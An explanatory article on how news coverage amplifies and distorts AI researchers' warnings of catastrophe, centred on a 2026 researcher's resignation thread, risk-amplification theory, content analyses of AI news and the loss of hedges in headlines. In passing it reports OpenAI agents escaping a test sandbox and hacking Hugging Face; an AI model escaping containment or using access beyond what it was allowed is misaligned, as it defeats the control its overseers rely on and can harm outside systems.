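# How the news media amplify and distort AI researchers' warnings of catastrophe

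## How does an AI researcher's warning become news?

Since 2023, some of the people who build and study advanced artificial intelligence have warned publicly that it could cause a catastrophe. Several worked at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and resigned around the time they spoke. Most people come across such a warning second-hand, in a headline, a television interview or a friend's screenshot, after someone else has decided which part to pass on. The most reported recent case began on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in seven posts on the social network X.

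Coverage of these warnings often treats two different risks as one. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Extinction risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which all humans die. A person can take catastrophic risk seriously and still dismiss extinction risk. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks that AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, deserve a proper debate. He also complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things.

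Amplification is the growth in a warning's audience and emotional force as the media and the public pass it on. Distortion is a change in the warning's content between the researcher and the audience. Either can happen without the other. A newspaper that prints a researcher's full statement for ten million readers amplifies it without distorting it, while a colleague who misquotes it over lunch distorts it without amplifying it.

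A worried researcher can take a warning to an employer, a regulator, a legislature, or the press and social media. An employer can change or stop a project at once, but the warning may not get past the managers who hear it. A regulator can investigate and punish if the law gives it power over the matter. A legislature can write new law, though usually slowly. The press and social media can't order anyone to act, but they reach far more people than the other three.

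### The social amplification of risk

The usual account of how a warning grows comes from research on nuclear power and toxic waste. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why a hazard that technical experts rate as minor can alarm the public and have serious consequences for society. One of their main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought it unlikely that the escaping radioactivity would kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and reduced the use of reactors worldwide. They borrowed the word "amplification" from communications theory to describe the process by which a seemingly minor hazard led to such large effects.

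The process starts with a signal, which is any event or statement that conveys information about a risk. A signal carries facts, inferences, value judgements and symbols, but its later effect depends most on what it seems to portend. A train crash that kills many people may cause little stir beyond their families, because everyone understands trains, while a small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause a great deal, because it suggests that nobody has the technology under control. Kasperson and colleagues drew up a short table of events with potentially high signal value. One entry is the resignation of regulators or corporate officials "in conscience", which they expected the public to take as a sign that the managers are concealing the risks and should not be trusted. The Coxon affair, 38 years later, came close to fitting this description.

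The signal then passes through what the framework calls amplification stations. These include the news media, activist groups, public agencies, opinion leaders, circles of friends and the scientist who first reports the risk. Each station selects some of the information it receives, interprets it, attaches values to it and sends on what is in effect a new message. This filtering can start well before journalists get involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency, aware of public worry about food and groundwater, concentrated its assessment of the fumigant ethylene dibromide on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source. The public heard about tainted food and water from the start, but not about polluted air.

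A large volume of information about a hazard amplifies public concern, whether or not the information is accurate. Open dispute among experts also amplifies it, because such dispute tends to make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic detail and words with strong associations add to the concern as well. For example, people associate nuclear energy with the mushroom cloud.

People then interpret the news using mental shortcuts, compare notes with their peers and fit it into what their political group already thinks. If the issue enters a campaign, partisans amplify it further. Secondary effects follow, such as political pressure, new regulation, falling sales and lost trust in institutions. Each of these is news too, so it can start another round of public response. The effects also spread to bystanders. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or,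 French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but consumption from all producers then fell by more than a quarter.

The same process can also make a risk seem smaller, which the framework calls attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues gave indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of hazards that the public worried about too little in the 1980s. Most AI warnings were also attenuated, dropping out of the news after a day.

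The framework's originators denied that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, because the public's reaction is part of what determines the harm. For AI, there is also a practical difficulty in claiming that the press exaggerates the risk, because nobody has measured the probability of a catastrophe and there is no agreed figure to compare the coverage with. It is much easier to check whether the press changed a researcher's claim, by comparing the report with the original words.

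*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested how messages about risk change as people relay them, using 154 volunteers in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles that balanced the dangers and benefits of either nuclear energy, a topic people dread, or food additives, which they dread less. That person wrote a message for the next, and so on through eight positions. The share of negative statements rose along the nuclear chains but did not change significantly along the food additive chains. At the sixth position, the experimenters split every chain in two and gave one branch the original articles again. People in that branch garbled 20% of the statements they passed on, compared with 61% in the other branch, but their messages about nuclear energy were not significantly less negative.

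The result is relevant to researchers who expect to clear up misunderstandings in a follow-up post, but it deserves somewhat less weight because the study had only seven chains per topic and most participants were in their early twenties. They also wrote about subjects other than AI, for one stranger at a time and without an editor.

Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) state in *The social amplification of risk framework* that their approach is a framework and not a theory, and they report critics' complaint that it cannot be tested and is useful at most for analysing events afterwards. The framework also predates social media. Their review adds platforms to the list of stations and notes that ripples can now cross the world in minutes. It also cites work suggesting that people on social media link self-promotion to risk debates, which makes them a different sort of relay from a newspaper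 desk. The framework is therefore a good checklist of where to look in the Coxon case, but nobody could have used it on 7 September to predict that the thread would spread.

### Warnings before September 2026

Coxon's argument was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four notable exits or mass statements since 2023, several from people more senior than Coxon. The ones that come up most often are these:

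- **May 2023.** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, and told the *New York Times* that he now expected general AI much sooner than he once had.
- **May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
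- **May 2024.** Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, left the same month.
- **February 2026.** Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a letter saying that the world was in peril.
- **July 2026.** More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, among them Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter. It asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, that is, for slowing it on purpose.

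These warnings differed. Sharma's letter, as quoted in the news report *'World in peril'* (2026), warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not of AI alone. Leike's best-known line is a complaint about a company's priorities and does not mention deaths. The July letter asked for a policy. Only the one-sentence statement focused on extinction, and it gave no probability or date.

### The Coxon case in order

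Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. In his opening post, he said that he had spent three years doing this at OpenAI and Anthropic, that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, and "self-improving" means that the AI does the research needed to build its successor.

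Coxon made most of his argument in the later posts. He predicted systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private. He thought that OpenAI's staff had mostly not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly. He objected to a private company taking such a gamble on everyone's behalf. He then called himself optimistic about coordination, thought that agreements between US labs to slow down had become more realistic, and said that preventing a global race "may require" costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. In the last post, he asked other lab researchers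 whether they wanted to carry on.

The thread's most quoted sentence is a claim about what insiders believe, and it offers no separate evidence that they are right. The thread also discloses no misconduct. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about where the pressure to race would lead. He had been at Anthropic for only four months of the three years and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. His critics and defenders soon cited these facts.

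According to Lambert, Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert also suspects, but doesn't claim to know, that Coxon told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the word. He regards both as normal practice. An interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns of catastrophe, came out on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast the same day, perhaps by chance.

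Within hours, three researchers still working at Anthropic backed Coxon's account. On the morning of 9 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that one of them, Evan Hubinger, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), also personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, an estimate that soon became a separate news story. The other two were the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton. Benton called the account "broadly accurate".

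Television followed on 9 September. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the presenter Geoff Bennett discussed the posts with Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter at the *Journal*, so PBS viewers heard the *Journal*'s account of them. Coxon himself spoke to Anderson Cooper. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reduced that interview to the message that nobody needs to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he compared the development of AI to the film *Terminator*, himself supplying the kind of symbol that Kasperson and colleagues had in mind.

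Small details changed as the warning spread. When Coxon appeared on ABC's Sunday politics programme on 13 September, ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher. In his own thread, he said he had worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. The error is minor, but it makes the warning seem more authoritative, since an audience will reasonably assume that a safety researcher has studied the danger professionally. By 17 September, Coxon had become someone to call when other AI news broke. PBS had him on that day, in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026), after OpenAI announced six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models.

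In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve its capabilities. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), broadcast that Sunday, he said "We need to slow down" and accused the industry of having lied about the risks for too long.

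Amodei and Coxon partly agree: both think that a commercial race makes the danger worse and that labs should move more slowly. But Coxon was ready to consider a temporary ban on capability gains, while Amodei promised that progress "will still seem fast". Coxon's deeper objection, that a private company should not make this decision, also applies to a slowdown led by Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised the same objection from outside, asking whether the industry should police itself when the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning the race. He also noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably to Amodei's essay.

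In the framework's terms, the essay was a secondary effect that immediately became a new signal. This assumes Coxon's thread prompted the essay, or at least influenced its timing. But Amodei gave the speed of recent progress as a reason, and he had written at length about AI's risks before.

### How far the thread travelled

The view counts rose by the hour in the first days, so a figure means little without its date.

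| Post on X | Views | When counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September 2026 | over 115 million | 9 September 2026 | Axios |
| Coxon, September 2026 | over 100 million | "within days", in an article of 10 September 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | date of count not given | Lichtenberg |
| Sharma, February 2026 | roughly 1 million | first 48 hours | Lichtenberg |

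The later figure for Coxon is lower, presumably because Lichtenberg used a round number. By Lichtenberg's figure, Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and about 100 times as many as Sharma's. If Leike's total had built up over two years, the first ratio understates how much faster Coxon's post drew views. The comparison leaves out Hinton, who spoke through a newspaper, and the July letter, which has no comparable count.

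Even a dated count is a loose measure of how many people received the warning. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can generate several, but the summary above the Associated Press story in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described the posts as "seen by 100 million people". The count in Axios is for the post that announced the resignation. The optimism about coordination comes five posts later, and fewer readers will have seen it. The count also omits people who learned of the story from television, newspapers or celebrities such as the singer Sheryl Crow, who urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

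### Why this warning and not the others?

Commentators offered several explanations within a week. All are plausible, but each is hard to reconcile with at least one of the earlier warnings.

Lichtenberg gave weight to the colleagues who confirmed the story. A company can dismiss one person's resignation as a grievance, but that is harder when the head of alignment science says the person who left is right. This also fits the 1988 framework, in which people more readily believe a factual statement when different sources repeat it. But more than 1,100 insiders, including some founders, backed the July letter, and by Lichtenberg's own account it caused much less of a stir. The colleagues' endorsements were also not fully independent of each other. Lambert, who accepts that Coxon acted in good faith, says that people at the labs work with "a religious energy" and that the environment skews their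 sense of where the technology is going. If so, the agreement of three colleagues is good evidence that insiders share Coxon's fear, but weaker evidence that the fear is justified.

Lambert's explanation starts with conditions outside the field. He compares earlier warnings about AI risk to matches that went out because the world was too damp to catch, and writes that events in 2026 dried it. He names an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the incident at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) quotes her colleague Emily Forlini making a similar point. Forlini said that OpenAI's agents gave the public a tangible example of AI going wrong when they escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them during tests, and hacked the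 site. She also mentioned worry about data centres and jobs. This explains the difference between Coxon and Sharma, who resigned in February, better than it explains the July letter, which also followed the escape of two OpenAI models from a sandbox and came only weeks before Coxon. Perhaps alarm needed time to build up, but the explanation is hard to refute if a delay can be added wherever it needs one.

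Fear may make the best story. Lambert calls it the simplest one, the one "people cannot look away from", and the chain experiment gives this some support, since its messages about the dreaded topic grew darker. But fear alone doesn't explain why some warnings get more attention than others, because Hinton's was frightening too. The explanation works better when applied to wording. Lichtenberg describes Leike's post as nearly identical to Coxon's, and they do belong to the same genre, but readers have to care about a company's internal priorities to be interested in "shiny products", while "could kill us all by the end of the decade" gets their attention without that.

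The last explanation is political. Lichtenberg argues that the Overton window, the policy analyst Joseph Overton's name for the range of ideas the public will entertain, had opened wider than ever for talk of an AI apocalypse. He cites the politicians in Britain and from both US parties who reacted within about 48 hours. But the thread already had tens of millions of views when they responded, so their reaction may be a result of its reach rather than a cause of it, and Lambert suspects that many of them were jumping on a bandwagon. Senator Bernie Sanders, however, had been working on a bill to pause AI development, so some of the political interest came before the thread.

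A single case cannot show which of these accounts is right, because the events of the second week of September happened so close together. Hubinger's reply, the *Journal* story, the podcast and the first broadcasts all came within about a day of the thread, and each could have amplified the others, since editors cover what is spreading and coverage spreads it further. There is no comparison case in which Coxon posted the same words without the endorsements, or in a year without the Hugging Face incident. The earlier resignations are poor substitutes because they differed from Coxon's in wording, timing and press arrangements all at once.

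Research on risk news has run into the same difficulty. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) note that the field lacks plain criteria for saying whether amplification has occurred, and that studies of a single event cannot show how large it was compared with other news. They instead searched 271,854 US news articles from 2000 to 2021 for general risk vocabulary and found 14 events that stood out. They also found that Covid-19 had pushed other risk news aside. The size of Coxon's audience may also have depended partly on what else was in the news that week. An hourly record of his view count, compared with the times of Hubinger's reply and the first broadcasts, would at least rule out any cause that came after the steepest part of the rise.

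## How much AI news is about catastrophe, and in what tone?

In *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post*, published five days after Coxon posted his thread, the media columnist Kurtz (2026) described a "flood" of AI doomsday coverage. But researchers who counted articles from earlier years found that only a few per cent mentioned catastrophe. They disagree more about the tone of the rest, which some describe as promotional and others as wary.

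### How researchers count the news

Researchers measure news coverage through content analysis. They choose the outlets, dates and search terms, then discard articles that match the search but aren't about the subject. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 48,201 articles using the terms "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and kept 8,924. The rest mentioned AI in passing or matched by accident, as stories about Air India did.

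Researchers then write a coding scheme, a list of questions that coders answer for every article. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) used a scheme with 40 variables, one of which recorded whether an article gave more weight to AI's benefits or its drawbacks. Two people can read the same article differently, so several coders code the same batch of articles and the researchers calculate how much they agree. A common statistic for this, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The three graduate students who coded articles for *Disappointment or hype?* generally scored above 0.80, which is high.

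Three students can classify 208 articles by hand but not 40,000, so the larger studies use a language model. The researchers classify a sample themselves and compare the model's answers with their own. Precision is the fraction of the items the model put in a category that belong there. Recall is the fraction of the items that belong in a category that the model put there. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1.

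The same model can sort harms well under one classification scheme and badly under another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.90 with the seven broad categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers six countries. It scored 0.60 with a longer list of narrower categories in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 27 countries.

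### The share that mentions catastrophe

In their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues searched a worldwide database of online news for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only articles from national outlets with a political rating, and could download 42,853 of them. GPT-4o classified 16,312 of these as reporting at least one negative effect of AI, then sorted the effects by type. An article could count under several types.

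| Type of harm | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance on AI, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | sexual deepfakes, child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | loss of control over AI, extinction | 7.2% |
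| Environmental | energy and water use | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles fell into the existential category, which is 7.2% of the articles that reported harm and 2.8% of all the AI articles in the sample. Besides extinction, the category includes loss of control and wars that result from it, so it is closer to catastrophic risk. The share of articles that mentioned the death of all humans was probably smaller.

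GPT-4o's mistakes make these figures approximate. Allaham and colleagues dropped half of their 12 broad categories because the model missed too many cases, and kept existential risk because its recall was at least 0.70. They checked 1,060 harm summaries by hand and found that the model had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. Errors of this size don't change the figures much. If recall was 0.70 and precision 0.65, for example, the false alarms would nearly cancel the missed cases, and the true figure would be about 6.7% instead of 7.2%.

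The sample may be a bigger problem. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so subscription newspapers have less weight than they should. The sample also leaves out Latin America and everything not written in English.

According to Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes a common complaint about extinction stories, that an "AI panic" in journalism diverts attention from present harms such as discrimination and pollution. In the table's 27-country sample, however, privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13% of the articles on harm, nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risk. The complaint fits environmental damage better, since existential risk received almost four times as much attention. But a count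 of articles can't show that coverage of one subject reduced coverage of another, because editors might have ignored AI's environmental damage anyway.

AI news mentioned catastrophe even less often before late 2022, when OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT set off a boom in coverage. Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and the articles that used it tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic. Even mass unemployment came up in just five articles. AI coverage in these papers had peaked in 2019 and did not surge until 2023, so this quiet year is a poor guide to later coverage.

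According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz studied 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare.

### Wary, promotional or both

The three American newspapers differed a good deal in tone. Vicsek and colleagues found that more articles stressed benefits than costs (46% to 37%), but the *Journal*, which published nearly half the sample, accounts for that lead.

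| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% | 18% |
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |

The "costs" in these articles were seldom disasters. The most common cost, raised in 53% of all the articles, was that AI did not work very well. About a quarter of the articles raised bias or inequality, and about as many raised power and regulation. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. Grand promises were rare and usually came in a sentence or two from someone building the product. Articles about AI falling short of earlier promises were more common.

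The tone varied widely with the sources the journalist cited. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 that cited nobody with a stake. Of the 32 articles that cited a former employee of a tech company, 56% stressed costs. Former employees like Coxon were already a source of critical coverage before anyone resigned over superintelligence. This doesn't prove that the source sets the tone, because a journalist who has decided to write a critical article may look for a former employee to quote.

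Piper and Pearman asked how much of this wariness is about AI. They compared articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified the moral of each story, reduced it to keywords and rated the article as negative, neutral or positive. North American articles had keywords such as "risk", "greed" and "skepticism" more often than the others, and keywords such as "progress" and "cooperation" less often.

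They then compared the AI stories with 4,000 articles that had matched the search terms but were not mainly about AI. In North America, the estimated probability that an article was negative was 33% for AI stories and 41% for the comparison articles. Elsewhere, the figures were 13–15% and 15–25%. So North American journalists wrote more negatively than journalists elsewhere about both AI and other topics, but they were less negative about AI than about the other topics.

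A second calculation is less convincing. North American stories about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than stories from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was. They conclude that much of the caution goes with a general habit of negativity. But an article about a danger will be negative because of its subject, so the adjustment may remove some of the concern about AI that it was meant to isolate. The comparison with other news avoids this problem, although the other articles were rejects from a search for AI stories and are not a random sample of the news.

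*Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They found a recurring story of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI's impact is unavoidable but nobody knows where it will lead. Neither "wary" nor "promotional" quite describes that story. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change. Magalhães argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists served the interests of the big technology companies. If the study is right, the danger in a warning like Coxon's fits the usual story, but the claim that labs could agree to slow down contradicts the idea that AI is coming regardless.

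The summary reports which themes these newspapers covered but not how often. Ranieri reached a harsher verdict in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, which analysed 104 articles from *Folha* and its rival *O Globo* and judged the coverage superficial and uncritical, with little diversity of opinion.

### What left and right worry about

Allaham and colleagues took the political leaning of each outlet from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. Across the 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-wing outlets' articles on harm and 6.8% of left-wing outlets'. Outlets near the centre reported less on nearly every kind of risk. The largest figure, 23.1%, came from right-wing outlets in Oceania, but the sample contained very few articles from them.

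The six-country study looked more closely at the United States, using 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. About a fifth of the American articles on harm mentioned the safety failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that ranges from chatbots with weak guardrails to human extinction. Within this category, Allaham and colleagues noticed that left-wing outlets wrote about systems that were unreliable or easy to trick, while right-wing outlets wrote about mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation. They gave examples but did not count how often each theme occurred. Only about 460 articles came from right-wing outlets, so a few writers could have produced the pattern.

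The researchers found no partisan language in coverage of AI safety, though it was common in coverage of other risks. Right-wing outlets reported that officials might use AI to "push a leftist agenda", and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported that AI might spread far-right conspiracy theories, and that police had wrongly arrested a pregnant Black woman after a facial recognition error. As late as October 2024, American outlets disagreed about which safety problem deserved coverage, but they had not yet made AI safety a partisan dispute.

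The same team ran both studies, drew the articles from the same news database and period, and used the same model to code them. Many articles probably appear in both, so the second study adds detail to the first but does not independently confirm it.

### Is AI coverage mainly hype?

Some evidence supports the charge that the press sensationalizes AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, just after ChatGPT became popular. Many were sensational and preoccupied with "impending dangers", and only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other 87% were not all warnings, since a headline can also be neutral. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025), a review of 55 academic articles, reports that news stories gave ethical questions more prominence after ChatGPT, but discussed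 them in alarmist and speculative terms.

The same review finds that coverage in general is positive, concerned with economics and reliant on industry sources. Nielsen thinks this is the larger fault. A 2018 study of British news found that nearly 60% of AI articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, although many technologists complained to Nielsen of relentless negativity and an obsession with "killer robots". A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Felix Simon, a researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, says of more recent coverage that journalists tend to take AI developers' claims at face value.

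The findings differ partly because they cover different periods. The British industry figures are from 2018, the year Vicsek and colleagues studied ended before ChatGPT existed, and the alarming headlines came just after its launch. ChatGPT may have made the press more alarmist, but it is hard to tell by how much because research methods changed at the same time. Vicsek and colleagues point out that coverage grew so much after the launch that most researchers switched to analysing headlines or parts of articles. A headline has room for one idea, and the editor usually picks the most striking one, so a study of headlines will find more alarm than a study of full texts even if journalists have not changed how they write.

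Averages also hide short bursts of coverage. The 27-country sample covers about 148 weeks. If outlets published evenly through that time, a week in which every AI article was about extinction would raise the average by less than one percentage point. People who followed the news that week would remember little else, and their memory of it would be accurate. An average also counts a paragraph on an inside page and the lead item on the evening news equally, although their audiences may differ enormously.

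A small share can also mean a large number of articles. Two of the studies in Sanguinetti's review found about six times as many AI articles in the six months after ChatGPT's launch as in the six months before. If the share about catastrophe had stayed the same, a regular reader would have seen about six times as many articles about it.

The rest of the dispute comes from different meanings of "hype". Vicsek and colleagues define it as extremely optimistic expectations combined with a rise in coverage, so a story about extinction can't count as hype, however exaggerated it is. Other people use the word for any exaggeration of AI's power, frightening or hopeful. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, combines the two main complaints about the press, that it is sensational and that it is uncritical of industry. He argues that the technology industry persuaded journalists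 to "hyperventilate over hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". The figures on sources make it plausible that journalists would repeat what insiders tell them. But his argument fits the years before 2026 less well, because insiders then mostly talked about products, and the articles that quoted only insiders were the most cheerful.

### September 2026

No published content analysis appears to cover the period since Coxon resigned. Piper and Pearman's study came out in October 2026, but the newest articles it analyzed are from September 2024. The only accounts of the burst of coverage since the resignation are the impressions of people who watched it, several of whom were politically partisan.

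Those impressions suggest that the politics had changed. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) wrote for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters that the press seemed to be campaigning for "regulatory capture", or rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. He thought CBS had left viewers to decide for themselves. Graham's (2026) Fox News column, *Networks embrace their latest form of panic*, likened the warnings to earlier alarm about global warming. President Trump called the fears a "hoax". From the other side, Decoding Fox News (2026) reviewed 20 hours of the network's output and reported in *Fox News: Who Cares if AI Kills Us All!* that the network had spent the week defending the AI industry.

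In 2022–24, right-wing outlets gave existential risk slightly more room than left-wing ones. The two columns and the hostile newsletter suggest that this has reversed, but they are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. An article that mocks the idea of extinction also still mentions it, so a count of mentions might show right-wing outlets covering it as much as ever. Not every critic objected to the alarm. Linehan (2026) complained in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers", a fault that measures of tone would not detect.

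A content analysis of that September would show how large the burst was and which outlets drove it, but not whether journalists reported the warnings accurately. A newspaper that gave catastrophe only 3% of its AI coverage could still misquote every researcher. None of these studies compares an article with the researcher's own words. Vicsek and colleagues told their coders to ignore whether an article presented a cost as possible or certain, unless it called the cost unlikely. Under that rule, an article quoting Hubinger's estimate of "above 10%" and an article stating that AI will kill everyone would receive the same code. Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every harm as a short summary before sorting it, so a "could" in the original might disappear before the harms were counted.

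## How does uncertainty get lost between a researcher's words and a headline?

Coxon and Hubinger published their warnings on X in posts of a few sentences each, so anyone can compare a news story with the post it reports and see which words changed. The journalists who covered the two men seldom invented anything, but when they shortened the posts, they cut some of the words that expressed uncertainty.

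### What can drop out

A hedge is a word or figure that marks how sure a speaker is, such as "could" or "above 10%". Compression of uncertainty is the loss of hedges, conditions and dates when someone shortens a claim. Suppose a researcher thinks that if companies build superintelligence before they know how to control it, there is a 20% chance that it will kill everyone within ten years. A headline writer can lose:

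- the probability, so that a 20% chance becomes "could" or even "will"
- the condition, so that the claim also covers a future in which nobody builds superintelligence
- the time limit, so that ten years becomes "soon", or there is no date at all
- the believer, so that one person's opinion becomes a company's position or a plain fact
- the kind of system, so that superintelligence becomes "AI", which most readers know as a chatbot

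The condition is easy to overlook because the number looks the same without it. If this researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will build such a system, the overall risk of extinction from it is half of 20%, or 10%. A headline that reports the 20% without the condition doubles the researcher's estimate of the overall risk.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) left out two conditions from a warning by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon's thread. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) printed both. Christiano expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and if that happened, "most people could die". Semafor quoted only "most people could die" from this passage.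 It also quoted Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control, so readers saw some uncertainty, but they could not tell that the deaths depended on two earlier steps. Semafor's headline was about human extinction, although Christiano had written "most people".

### From "could" to "will"

Mediaite, an American website about the news media, covered Coxon's thread at 7:49 the next morning. Its article, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Burns It All Down as He Quits* (Durante, 2026), changed every part of the claim that could be changed.

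| Part of the claim | Coxon's thread | Durante's headline |
|---|---|---|
| Believer | "the people building AI" | Coxon |
| Probability | "could kill us all" | "Will Kill Us All" |
| Time limit | "by the end of the decade" | "Within a Decade" |
| Kind of system | "superhuman systems", expected soon | "AI" |
| Condition | none in this sentence, but a later post is optimistic about coordination | none |

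"Will" is the worst of these changes because it turns a possibility into a certainty. Durante put it inside quotation marks, although the phrase appears nowhere in the thread, and used it again in his opening sentence. Further down, he reproduced the original post with its "could", so anyone who read that far could have corrected the headline.

The change in whose belief is reported is easier to miss. Coxon's sentence reports what AI's builders think, so if they fear AI, it would be true even if AI turned out to be harmless. The headline is a forecast that would be false in that case. A reporter could check Coxon's sentence by interviewing people at the labs, but would have to wait until 2036 to check the headline.

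Durante's version of the claim is more certain than Coxon's but less urgent. If "the end of the decade" means the end of 2030, Coxon's date was a little over four years away, while Durante's "within a decade" allows until September 2036.

Lack of space doesn't explain why headlines drop a researcher's uncertainty. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* includes the speaker, the figure and the time limit of Hubinger's estimate in a 15-word headline. Durante's headline is longer, at 18 words, but half of them describe the resignation.

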